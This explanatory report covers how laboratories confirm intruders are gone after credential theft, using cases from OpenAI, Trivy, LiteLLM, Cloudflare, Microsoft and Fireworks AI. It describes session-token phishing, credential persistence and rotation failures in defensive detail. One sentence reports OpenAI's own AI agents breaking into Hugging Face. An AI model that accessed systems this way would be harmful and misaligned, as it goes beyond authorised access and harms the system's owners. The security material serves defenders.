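# Verifying that attackers are gone after credentials are stolen at AI laboratories

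## What can a stolen login open at an AI laboratory?

Incident response is an organisation's work after someone breaks into its computer systems. At a company that develops AI models, the break-in may start with a stolen credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request), an SSH key (a file that lets an engineer log in to a remote machine) or a certificate. The company then has to shut the intruder out and show that they are gone. The second task is harder because, in most records, an intruder with a valid credential is hard to tell from the employee who owns it.

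AI laboratories also risk losing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights has the model and no need to come back, and nothing the laboratory does to its logins afterwards undoes the copying. Most thieves may only want to run models at someone else's expense. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports a warning from Google's security teams about criminals who run language models on other companies' accounts, in some cases at over $100,000 in a single day. The identity company Okta, in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes sellers who offer such access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. At first, a laboratory usually can't tell whether a thief wants the weights or free use of its models.

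### How thieves get hold of credentials

Most companies ask for a second factor at login, such as a code or a tap on a phone, so a stolen password is of little use by itself. But the second factor protects only the login. After that, the service issues a session token, a string that the browser stores as a cookie and that lets anyone holding it act as the user without logging in again. Thieves have therefore shifted from stealing passwords to stealing these tokens.

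Attackers can steal a session token with a phishing page that relays the login. Elastic Security Labs' *Detecting Tycoon 2FA AiTM attacks across Entra ID and Google Workspace* describes the sequence. The victim follows a link to a copy of the company's login page and types a password, which the page passes to the real service. The password is correct, so the service sends its usual second-factor prompt, and the victim approves it. Every login check works as designed, and the service issues a session token, but the relay takes the token before it reaches the victim's browser. In a variant called device-code phishing, the victim enters a code on the genuine login page, which approves a session that belongs to the attacker.

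These attacks are cheap and fast. Criminals can rent Kali365, a kit the FBI warned about in May 2026, for around $250 a month, according to Business Standard's *Is multi-factor authentication enough?*. In April 2026 one campaign reached more than 35,000 people at about 13,000 organisations in less than two days, according to Microsoft figures cited in IT-Online's *Attackers are stealing signed-in sessions to get around MFA* (2026). The security firm Huntress followed another campaign from July to September, in which an attacker broke into email accounts at 79 organisations. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) describes two cases from that campaign in which the attacker was using the session twelve minutes and four minutes after the victim reached the second-factor prompt. Police action has had little lasting effect. Microsoft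 and Europol led a seizure of over 300 domains from the leading kit, Tycoon 2FA, in March 2026, but its operators adapted within weeks. Passkeys and hardware security keys defeat most fake login pages because they work only on the genuine website, but they don't protect a token that malware later copies off the laptop.

That malware, the second route, is called an infostealer. It copies saved passwords and cookies from a browser and sends them to its operator. Researchers at NordVPN counted about 52.4 billion stolen cookies in a year of infostealer data, though many of them must have expired. Okta describes one infected machine whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV. The stolen data included ChatGPT session data from the user's third browser profile. Thieves use tools that search stolen data specifically for AI services' session tokens. If a laboratory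 employee stays logged in to a work account in a browser at home, malware on that computer can steal the session.

Attackers can also reach programmers through the packages of ready-made code they routinely download. On 11 May 2026 a hacking group released 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a popular toolkit for building web applications, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports. The malware infected the machines of two OpenAI employees and searched for credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the company was already rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, but these two machines did not have them yet.

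Attackers can get some credentials without stealing them from a person. Programmers leave keys in code that anyone can read, and Motherboard found strangers collecting OpenAI API keys from public projects on the coding site Replit. Keys also leak from suppliers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who break into a software vendor, take the keys stored there and use them to enter its customers' systems. WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, which sell services to software developers, disclosed hacks around the start of November 2026, according to *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026). A laboratory's key can be stolen from a supplier even if the laboratory's staff made no mistake and its machines were not compromised.

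Stolen logins are only one way in. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, lists software flaws as the most common way in during 2025, at 32%, with voice phishing at 11% and email phishing at 6%. A laboratory that finds a phished login should therefore not assume that the intrusion began there. It also should not assume that there was only one intruder. Where one group broke in and passed the access to another, the median time to the hand-off was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

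### How the theft comes to light

In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim organisation found the first evidence itself. An outside party notified the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%, usually with a ransom demand.

A company may learn that credentials have been stolen from an employee who has second thoughts about a login page, or from monitoring software. In the campaign that Huntress followed, Microsoft's own sign-in monitoring independently flagged several of the attacker's addresses. The warning may also come from outside the company, from a security researcher, a supplier that has found an intruder, or a reporter. Replit, for example, learned of the exposed OpenAI keys from Motherboard. Outside warnings matter because internal detection misses a good deal. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI tested a flaw in image-handling software against many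 companies over two months, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the targets' systems. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* reports that the researchers know of only one company that noticed, Shopify.

How much the laboratory knows at the start also depends on who reports the theft. An employee can usually name the account and say what hour they clicked the link. A researcher who has found a working token can show that it grants access, but doesn't know who else has used it or since when. The median dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and its detection, was 14 days across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases and 122 days in espionage cases.

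### From the laptop to the weights

An employee typically logs in once each morning to the identity provider, the central service that checks logins and issues tokens for the company's other systems. A thief who steals that session can try to reach the same systems as the employee. Those systems differ in what they hold and in what else the thief needs to get in.

| System | What it holds | What a thief usually needs besides the employee's session |
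|---|---|---|
| Chat, email, documents | Plans, design discussions, the occasional pasted password | Nothing |
| Code repositories | Training code, research methods, sometimes keys | Often nothing in the browser; a separate key or token to copy code in bulk |
| Build systems, which turn code into running software | Signing keys and the credentials of service accounts | A colleague's approval of a code change, or a service account's credential |
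| Training clusters | Running jobs, training data, models in training | An SSH key or short-lived certificate, often from a company-managed machine |
| Checkpoint storage | Saved copies of model weights | A storage permission of its own, which few people and some service accounts hold |

A service account is an account for software rather than a person. A signing key is a secret key used to prove that tokens or software are authentic, so anyone who holds it can forge them. The entries for clusters and checkpoint storage are based on common practice at large computing sites because AI laboratories publish little about their own arrangements.

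In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its AI designs, but did not reach the systems that held its code and user data, according to Digital Trends, which cites a New York Times report. The malware of May 2026 got further. It reached the source code repositories that the two employees could open and stole what OpenAI calls limited credential material. Those repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS and iOS. With a working certificate, a criminal could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as the real one, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so.

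The further credentials in the right-hand column of the table are a barrier only if the thief can't find them during the break-in. In the May incident, the repositories themselves contained credentials. Engineers' laptops also often hold SSH keys in a folder on the disk. Mandiant has seen one credential stealer check infected machines for AI command-line tools and use them to search for configuration files, where programmers tend to leave credentials.

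Mandiant advises giving the most sensitive infrastructure its own identity provider, or granting administrators their rights only for the time they need them. The advice is about virtualisation and backup systems, but the reasoning also applies to clusters and checkpoint storage. If the cluster has a separate login, an attacker who phishes an office session can reach only the office systems, whereas if one login covers everything, only the permissions on each system keep the attacker from the weights.

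A third way past the barrier, which requires no leaked key or weak cluster, is through the connections employees make between applications. Each connection gives one application standing permission to access another, and anyone who takes over the first application inherits that permission.

### The Hacktron case

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code through its public help forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron AI as a small firm in India. Another company, Discourse, hosted the forum, and visitors could sign in with their OpenAI accounts. With the help of Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers found a flaw in the forum software and took control of the server, where they could read users' login tokens.

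The stolen tokens were for a discussion forum but also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. One employee had linked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's account on GitHub, a site that stores code. Through that link, the researchers could read files in a private repository and suggest changes to it. They suggested one change, to a documentation file, to prove they had access, and OpenAI did not accept it. A stolen token could also lead to other services. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the researchers' own account, points out that people also connect Slack and email to ChatGPT.

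The researchers reached private code without using a password, phishing an employee or infecting a laptop. They needed no further credential to get from ChatGPT to the repository, because the employee's linked account already supplied it.

According to the researchers' timeline, which is in UTC, they controlled the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 on 25 July. Between 08:00 and 10:00 they sent a first report through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. They entered the employee accounts and made the suggested change between 13:30 and 15:30, then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report. The most serious access therefore came several hours after OpenAI had received a warning. These intruders were friendly and were adding to their own report, but a hostile intruder with the same tokens would have had just as much time to use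 them.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had narrowed what the forum's sign-in tokens could do and had revoked the affected tokens and sessions. Its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of code changes and of descriptive data about private repositories. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the paper that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, the methods that make its models faster and more efficient. They do not think it contains model weights.

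That is reassuring up to a point. The remark about weights is a belief about where OpenAI stores things, which is weaker evidence than a search of the records on the weights. The finding of "limited reads" fits what the researchers say they did, but OpenAI would have no such account to compare with its findings after a real theft. The flaw also existed before the researchers found it, and by their description, anyone who logged in to the forum before the fix could have lost a ChatGPT account in the same way. To rule out an earlier attacker, OpenAI would have had to examine the use of every forum token for as long as the flaw existed, a much bigger job than tracing one firm's work on one Saturday.

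The parties still differ on some details. Discourse told the Journal that it fixed its side on 25 July, while rootxharsh and colleagues say a fix was ready on 27 July. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty but said the award was for the flaw on its own side, since its rules excluded testing against the forum. In another incident that July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. After both incidents, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and that they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues".

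### What the laboratory has to establish

Responders divide their work into stages. Containment stops an intrusion from spreading or continuing. Eradication removes every means of access the attacker holds, including any persistence, which is access set up to survive the loss of the first credential. Recovery returns the laboratory's systems to normal use, with clean machines and new credentials. Closure is the formal decision that the incident is over.

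In practice the stages overlap. To contain the attack in May, OpenAI isolated the infected machines, revoked user sessions and restricted the release of new code. It also replaced every credential in the affected repositories, though the malware had taken only some of them. This was sensible because it is safest to assume that a thief has every credential they could have read. The Mac signing certificate took longer. Revoking it at once could have stopped users from installing or first opening genuine apps, so OpenAI set the full revocation for 12 June, a month after its announcement. Eradication was therefore unfinished while recovery was well under way. Until the revocation, OpenAI relied on a block on new notarisations. Notarisation is the Apple check that Mac apps normally pass before macOS will open them without a warning.

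Before closure, a laboratory has to establish four claims:

1. The stolen credentials no longer work.
2. The attacker has no other access.
3. The laboratory knows what the attacker read or copied.
4. The attacker altered nothing.

After a theft, a laboratory needs to know whether the stolen credentials still work, whether the attacker has any remaining access, what the attacker read and whether anything was changed. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one does little to answer the others. An engineer can check whether a stolen token still works by trying to use it, provided the laboratory has a full list of what was taken. Remaining access can't be tested this way, because it could be anywhere the attacker has been, and a search that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. The laboratory can only learn what the attacker read from records it was already keeping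 before the theft. Mandiant warns that a company with gaps in its logs may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. To show that nothing changed, the laboratory needs a trustworthy earlier copy for comparison, and an AI developer has to compare training code, data and checkpoints as well as ordinary software.

In its May statement, OpenAI "confirmed" that only limited credential material left the repositories and "validated" that its published software had no unauthorised modifications. It was more cautious about whether the attacker had come back by another way, reporting only that its analysis "has not identified" any follow-on access. That caution is appropriate because no investigation can list every way back in that an intruder might have left.

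Suppose Ruth, who trains models at a large AI laboratory, follows a link at nine on Monday morning to a page that relays her login to the real site. She approves the prompt on her phone. By the time she reports it at nine on Tuesday, an attacker has had a day's access to her chat, her email and her team's code through the stolen session. The SSH key she uses to log in to the training cluster is stored separately, on her laptop.

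## What makes a stolen credential stop working?

Resetting Ruth's password may not remove the attacker, who is using her session token and doesn't need the password. Only some identity providers cancel existing sessions when a password changes. In Microsoft's Entra ID, a reset cancels tokens the user obtained by typing the password, but not tokens obtained another way, such as with a hardware security key. Google's documentation lists a password change as a reason an app's long-lived token stops working, but only for tokens that give access to Gmail.

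Even a reset that ends Ruth's session at the identity provider may leave the attacker logged in to the applications that rely on it. When she opens the chat system or the code repository, the application checks with the identity provider once and then starts its own session, which can last for days. The reset also has no effect on the SSH key on her laptop or on any API keys the attacker found in her team's code.

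### What ends each kind of credential

How long a stolen credential keeps working depends mostly on how services check it. Some services look it up in a central list on every request, so deleting the entry disables the credential almost immediately. Others check only a signature and an expiry date inside the credential, without contacting the issuer. Those credentials work until they expire, unless the defender makes every service reject them sooner.

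| Credential | What ends it | How fast | How the defender confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A reset | At once for new logins; existing sessions may continue | Try the old password |
| Browser session | Ending it at the identity provider and in each application | Usually minutes, separately in each place | Reuse a saved copy of the old cookie, or check each application's list of open sessions |
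| Refresh token | Revocation at the identity provider | Minutes | Try to exchange it for a new access token |
| Self-contained access token | Expiry, or a live revocation check by the service | Often about an hour; minutes with live checks | Send it to each service that accepts it |
| API key | Deletion at the provider | Seconds to minutes | Make a harmless request with the old key |
| SSH key | Removing its public half from every machine that accepts it | At once for new connections; open ones continue | Try to log in to each group of machines |
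| SSH certificate | Expiry, or a revocation list on every machine | Hours if short-lived; otherwise when the list arrives | Try to log in to each group of machines |
| Temporary cloud credential | Expiry, or a rule that refuses older sessions | Up to 12 hours on many AWS roles; minutes with the rule | Make a harmless request with it |
| Kubernetes client certificate | Expiry, or replacing the authority that issued it | Often up to a year; as long as the replacement takes | Send a request to the cluster |
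| Signing key | Removing its public half from every system that trusts it | As slow as the last system to update | Sign a test token and check that each service refuses it |

A refresh token is a long-lived string that a program exchanges for short-lived access tokens. In Entra ID it lasts 90 days by default, and each exchange brings a new one, so a thief can keep renewing. An administrator can revoke all of a user's refresh tokens with one command. The thief then can't get another access token but can keep using the current one, which typically lasts 60 to 90 minutes. If Ruth's laboratory revokes her refresh tokens at 9:05, an access token issued at 9:04 could work until 10:34. Microsoft offers a faster method, continuous access evaluation, in which participating services receive notice of a revocation within about 15 minutes. Access tokens used with this method can last up to 28 hours,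 so the laboratory depends on that notice arriving.

Deleting Ruth's SSH key from her laptop doesn't disable the attacker's copy. The key has a private half and a public half, and each cluster machine keeps a list of the public halves it accepts or fetches that list from a central directory. The laboratory has to remove Ruth's public half from every list. It also has to close any connections the attacker already has open, because SSH checks the key only when a connection starts.

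A thief may need a temporary cloud credential for only a few minutes, so its short life can mislead a defender into thinking it harmless. CircleCI's *Reminder* describes a case from March 2026 in which a tampered copy of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, stole a temporary credential for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, from a customer's build system. An intruder then used the credential to get into the customer's AWS resources.

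AWS administrators can't delete a single temporary credential. Instead, they add a rule that refuses every session issued before a chosen time. The rule doesn't affect later sessions, so a thief who can still request new ones can quickly regain access. On Google Cloud, deleting a service account's key doesn't cancel the short-lived credentials already issued from it, so the administrator has to disable the account itself.

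Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run jobs on clusters, can't revoke an individual client certificate, and its standard set-up tool issues certificates that last a year. The defender can make a stolen certificate nearly useless by removing the permissions attached to the name on it, but certificates in the built-in administrators' group bypass those permissions. To disable one of these, the laboratory has to replace the certificate authority, the key that signs every certificate in the cluster, and then reissue them all. A laboratory that gave engineers long-lived administrator certificates may therefore have to interrupt training to disable a stolen one.

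A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token because the thief can use it to make new tokens for any user. Revoking existing tokens doesn't keep the thief out until every service stops trusting the key, which can take hours because services often store their list of trusted keys for that long. Keys that sign software take even longer to retire because customers' machines also trust them, which is why OpenAI took a month to retire its Mac certificate.

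### The order of work

The laboratory first determines the earliest time the theft could have happened. In Ruth's case that is nine on Monday, when she followed the link. If an examination of her laptop turns up malware from the previous Thursday, the laboratory uses Thursday instead. If it picks too early a time, it replaces some credentials unnecessarily, but too late a time can leave a working credential off the list.

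Next, responders list every credential the attacker could have reached from the stolen one. Ruth's list includes any password a colleague pasted into a message and any key in her team's code. If one of those keys opens a storage system, the responders have to search that system for credentials too, and they continue until they find nothing new. They should include everything the attacker could have read, as OpenAI did in May.

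The laboratory then stops the attacker from obtaining new credentials. It disables Ruth's account at the identity provider, suspends any service accounts on the list and pauses automated jobs that issue keys. Revocation has a lasting effect only after these steps, because an attacker who can still log in will collect a new token. The attacker may have created other access, such as an extra key, that would not be on a list of stolen credentials.

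After revoking the old credentials, staff issue new ones from machines they know to be clean. If someone creates a new SSH key on an infected laptop, the malware can copy it within seconds.

Finally, responders try the old credentials and check that each service refuses them, because a company can wrongly believe it has finished rotating them. Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, reports that an organisation told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont in August 2026 that it had rotated all its exposed credentials. Beaumont checked that its disclosure policy allowed testing, tried them and found that they still worked. This is one researcher's post about one unnamed organisation, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

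Responders rarely have a copy of a stolen session cookie to test, so they may have to rely on the application's own list of open sessions. They should repeat each test after an hour or two, in case some service was still using an old list of valid credentials during the first test.

### Why replacement has to happen all at once

Suppose a laboratory keeps 40 secrets in a central store, and an attacker holds the token of a service account that can read it. The staff replace 39 secrets between Monday and Wednesday but leave the last one, the service account's token, until Thursday because several jobs depend on it. Until then, the attacker can read each new secret as soon as it is stored. Revoking the token on Thursday stops the attacker from using it, but by then the attacker may have 39 new, valid credentials, even though the laboratory's records would show that all 40 secrets had been replaced.

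The remedy is to revoke every old credential before issuing any new one. In practice, the most important ones to revoke before issuing replacements are those that can read or issue other credentials. Revoking credentials first causes an outage, because automated jobs fail until they receive new ones, and a long training run may have to save a checkpoint and stop. Laboratories are therefore strongly tempted to replace credentials gradually, and one that hasn't rehearsed the outage will probably do so.

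### Trivy, February to March 2026

The makers of Trivy learned this through a breach that harmed many other companies. Developers often run the scanner automatically whenever they build their own software, on machines that also hold the keys for publishing it. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's build system in late February and stole a privileged access token. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) dates the theft to 27 February and traces the token to aqua-bot, a service account. At least 33 automated workflows across Aqua's projects used that one token. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) describes how, on 28 February, an intruder's automated program used a stolen token to take over Trivy's main repository, make it private and delete a long run of past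 releases.

Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated credentials, but later found that the rotation had been incomplete and that the attackers had kept access through credentials that still worked. Two sources offer explanations, and both may be true. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at once and that the rotation took a few days. It raises the possibility that an attacker with a valid token copied the new secrets during that time. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which Aqua revoked the automation accounts it knew about and the attackers continued with another user's token. That token appeared again in the next attack.

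The attackers struck on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC. Developers who use Trivy on GitHub usually refer to a version of its add-on by a tag, a label that points to a particular copy of the code. The attackers changed 76 of the 77 tags in the main add-on, and all seven in a second one, to point to code that stole credentials. They also used aqua-bot to publish a malicious release of Trivy itself. The stolen data was sent out before the normal scan began, so developers saw the usual results. Proulx says over 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub refer to the main add-on, though many would not have run during the attack.

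Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 that evening. But by its own figures, users were exposed until about 21:42 for the malicious release and 05:40 the next morning for the main add-on.

On 22 March, as Aqua was bringing in the incident-response firm Sygnia, the attackers still had access. At about 16:00 UTC they published two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software, and by 21:40 they had made internal Aqua repositories public. Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* attributes the two releases to separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, which the controls on GitHub did not cover. It attributes the exposed repositories to a service account with access to both of Aqua's GitHub organisations. According to CloudSEK, nobody had previously considered that account compromised. The malicious images were removed at around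 08:00 on 23 March, according to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

Proulx lists Docker Hub credentials among the secrets exposed during the build of the malicious 19 March release. The attackers may therefore have collected on 19 March the credentials they used three days later. If so, even a perfect inventory made on 1 March would have been out of date, and Aqua needed a new one each time the attackers returned.

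Proulx first wrote that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token. Another researcher, Adnan Khan, noticed that a scheduled job that relied on the token had failed six times in a row from 28 February and recovered on the evening of 1 March, as one would expect if Aqua had replaced it. So Aqua had dealt with the most obvious stolen credential, and the attackers returned anyway. Proulx also withdrew a claim that Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, had passed on the malicious release, because Homebrew had built its copy from clean source code. Counts of the altered tags vary slightly. Proulx gives 75 of 76, and one passage of Aqua's account gives 75.

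Proulx's article also identified a credential that Aqua had not replaced, a 2019 key for signing software packages. The malicious build had exposed the key, and on 20 March Aqua was still publishing its public half for users to trust. *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, the project's closing statement by itaysk (2026), reports a full credential reset that left no earlier credential valid, which Aqua had needed to achieve on 1 March.

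### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Mercor

The damage spread because the attackers stole credentials for publishing other people's software. Microsoft (2026) lists cloud keys, Kubernetes secrets, database logins and VPN settings among the malware's targets. It also reports that the campaign reached another scanner, KICS, on 23 March and LiteLLM a day later. LiteLLM is a free library that connects applications to AI models from different companies, and its developers ran Trivy as a security check.

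On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM were available on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the compromise originated with Trivy. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) says more firmly that the releases followed the exposure of an API token through Trivy. CloudSEK considers the link well supported, though nobody has published the build job that ran the malicious scanner or the record of the PyPI login that would settle it.

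Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was one of the companies affected. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers, and treats online reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. Mercor said it was one of thousands of firms hit through LiteLLM, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and that a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed. An AI laboratory could thus lose confidential information because a supplier used a library whose makers had run a compromised scanner.

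News coverage focused on the 40 minutes on 24 March, which gave many companies the wrong start date. Cardiet cites the security firm SOCRadar's analysis of timestamps in the stolen data. In 2,085 of the 2,188 records, one per organisation, collection had begun before 24 March. Those thefts probably came through Trivy, so a company that searched its logs only for the day of the LiteLLM release would have missed them.

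The credentials each victim had to replace depended on where Trivy had run. According to Sharma's analysis, on machines supplied by GitHub the malware could read only the secrets loaded by the job running Trivy. On a company's own build machines, it searched more than 50 file locations, including folders that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials.

LiteLLM told users at a public meeting that in three days its developers had deleted or rotated every key they considered "impacted or adjacent" and replaced the library maintainers' accounts. They also paused new releases until they had rebuilt the release system, which produced its first version on 30 March. Including the adjacent keys was right, since Aqua's trouble came from credentials near the ones it knew about. But on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published another malicious version, and LiteLLM acknowledged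 that its hardening after March had not prevented this. The October release is evidence about the company's defences, but it doesn't show that a credential stolen in March still worked.

### Cloudflare's four credentials

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had made a smaller version of the same mistake in 2023. That October, attackers broke into the customer-support system of Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider, and obtained Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed an access token and the logins of three service accounts, because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them.

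According to Cloudflare's February 2024 report, the attackers began exploring its systems on 14 November and used the missed credentials to enter its internal wiki and bug tracker. By 22 November they had set up lasting access and reached its source code. Cloudflare noticed them the next day and cut them off on 24 November. They had viewed 120 code repositories and prepared 76 of them for download. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether those 76 had left its network, so it treated them as stolen. It then replaced all of its more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems for signs of the attackers.

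An attacker can use a forgotten credential as easily as one in regular use. Cloudflare's staff believed nothing used the four credentials, so they could have deleted them without issuing replacements. If they were right, deletion would have broken nothing, and if they were wrong, some program would have failed and they would have discovered the mistake.

### The odds of missing none

Cloudflare's error rate was low, but a low rate isn't enough when there are many credentials to replace. Suppose a laboratory has to replace *n* credentials and has a probability *p* of missing each one, independently of the rest. On average it misses *n* × *p*, and the chance that it misses none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5,000 credentials and a 0.1% chance of missing each, it misses 5 on average and has about a 0.7% chance of missing none.

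To have a 50% chance of missing none, the laboratory would have to overlook no more than about one credential in 7,200. For a 95% chance, the rate would have to be about one in 97,500, far lower than people achieve by working through a list. Cloudflare missed four out of thousands. If the total was near 5,000, its rate was about 0.08%, close to the rate in the example.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because staff tend to overlook credentials in groups for a shared reason, as Cloudflare's did. Suppose the 5,000 credentials sit in 50 systems of 100 each, and the laboratory has a 0.1% chance of forgetting each system. The average number missed is still 5. The chance of missing none rises to about 95%, but any failure leaves at least 100 credentials working.

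A missed credential does harm only if the attacker has it. If the attacker copied a random tenth of the 5,000, the average number of stolen credentials that the laboratory misses falls to 0.5, and the chance that it misses none of them rises to about 61%. A second list that includes nine in ten of the credentials missing from the first would give the same improvement. The second list has to come from a different source, such as the cloud provider's register of issued keys, because a copy of the first inventory would have the same gaps. Cutting the number of long-lived credentials from 5,000 to 500 before any theft would also raise the chance of missing none to about 61%.

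## How do removed attackers get back in?

Suppose Ruth's laboratory has ended her sessions, removed her SSH key from the cluster, replaced every secret in her team's code and confirmed that the old credentials fail. The attacker had a day inside and may have used it to prepare a return. At 11:20 on Monday, for instance, they could have used Ruth's open session to add their own passkey to her account. A passkey lets its holder log in without a password, so the attacker could log in as Ruth again on Wednesday even if she had a new password.

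Attackers can also return without having prepared a way back in. They may find a working key in email they copied, exploit the same software flaw again, come in through a supplier, or phish Ruth a second time.

| Route back | Record that can reveal it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A new account, or new rights on an old one | The identity provider's log of account and role changes | Deleting the account or the right, and ending open sessions |
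| A login device or passkey added to an employee's account | The log of changes to login methods | Removing every method the employee can't produce in person |
| A key added to an account or machine | Each system's list of accepted keys, with creation dates | Deleting the key, and rebuilding any machine the attacker controlled |
| Permission granted to an outside app | The log of app approvals | Withdrawing the permission and deleting the app's own credentials |
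| A scheduled job or altered build step | The scheduler's job list and the version history of build files | Deleting the job and rebuilding from reviewed code |
| A copied signing key | Use of a token that the issuer has no record of issuing | Replacing the key and making every service reject the old one |
| The original software flaw, or a similar one | The service's request and error logs | Patching, isolating or removing the service |
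| Secrets in stolen messages or code | Download and mailbox-access logs, then use of a secret from an unfamiliar address | Revoking every secret in the stolen material |
| A supplier's access | The laboratory's own log of what the supplier's credential did | Cutting the connection, then issuing a narrower credential if needed |
| A second phishing of the same staff | Email logs and new sign-ins | Ending the new session and requiring passkeys or hardware keys |

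Carefully checking the laboratory's systems for changes can reveal accounts or jobs that attackers added, but it will not reveal that they copied a key or password, because copying changes nothing.

### Midnight Blizzard and the stolen email

Microsoft faced both problems in 2024 after a breach by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. By Microsoft's account, in late November 2023 the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. It then took over an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. The group created more applications, made a new user account to approve them, and gave the applications permission to read employees' mailboxes. Such an application reads mail with its own credential, so resetting the mailbox owner's password doesn't stop it.

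Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and told regulators that it had removed the group's access to the mailboxes on or about 13 January. On 8 March it reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get, or try to get, into other systems. The group had reached some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. The secrets it was trying included some that customers and Microsoft had shared by email. The group had also increased its password guessing by as much as tenfold between January and February. In April the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered affected federal agencies to look through their stolen correspondence with Microsoft and reset any credentials in it.

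Closing the mailboxes was necessary, but the group already had the email, and each secret in it would keep working until someone revoked it. Microsoft did not say in March how many secrets the group had found or how many still worked.

Cloudflare faced a smaller theft of the same kind in 2025. Attackers stole credentials from Salesloft, whose chatbot Cloudflare used on its website, and copied the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases between 12 and 17 August. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, searched the compromised data for credentials and found 104 of its own API tokens (Cloudflare, 2025). It saw no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all. It also urged customers to replace any credentials they had sent to its support staff, since Cloudflare could revoke only the tokens it had issued.

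Ruth's laboratory can run the same search on her mailbox, her chat history and her team's repositories. The search has to include old versions of files, because a key deleted from the current version remains in the history. Scanning software recognises most API keys by their format, but it would miss a message like "same password as the old cluster", so someone has to read the messages that mention logins.

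### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and holds keys that belong to many of them. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) dates the start of containment to the same day but gives no completion date. The company's first bulletin, issued on 9 October, reported that the intruder had reached secrets used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks had at that point found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or personal information, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. Fireworks had also reported that containment was under way before the second breach occurred.

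On 23 October an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines had a security incident. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 24 October an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks development machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected and stopped the intrusion that day. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Replacing Fireworks's internal credentials after the first breach would probably not have prevented this intrusion, because the intruder came in through another company's systems.

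There is little evidence that the second breach was the first attacker's return. Fireworks linked the early October intrusion to a criminal group but, as Claims Journal notes, gave no information about who was responsible for the later one. Many other thieves were active, and the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no flaw common to them and too little evidence to blame a single group. However, Fireworks later reported no further successful access to its customer platform by "the threat actor" as of 25 October. The singular may mean that the company suspects one group, or it may be loose wording.

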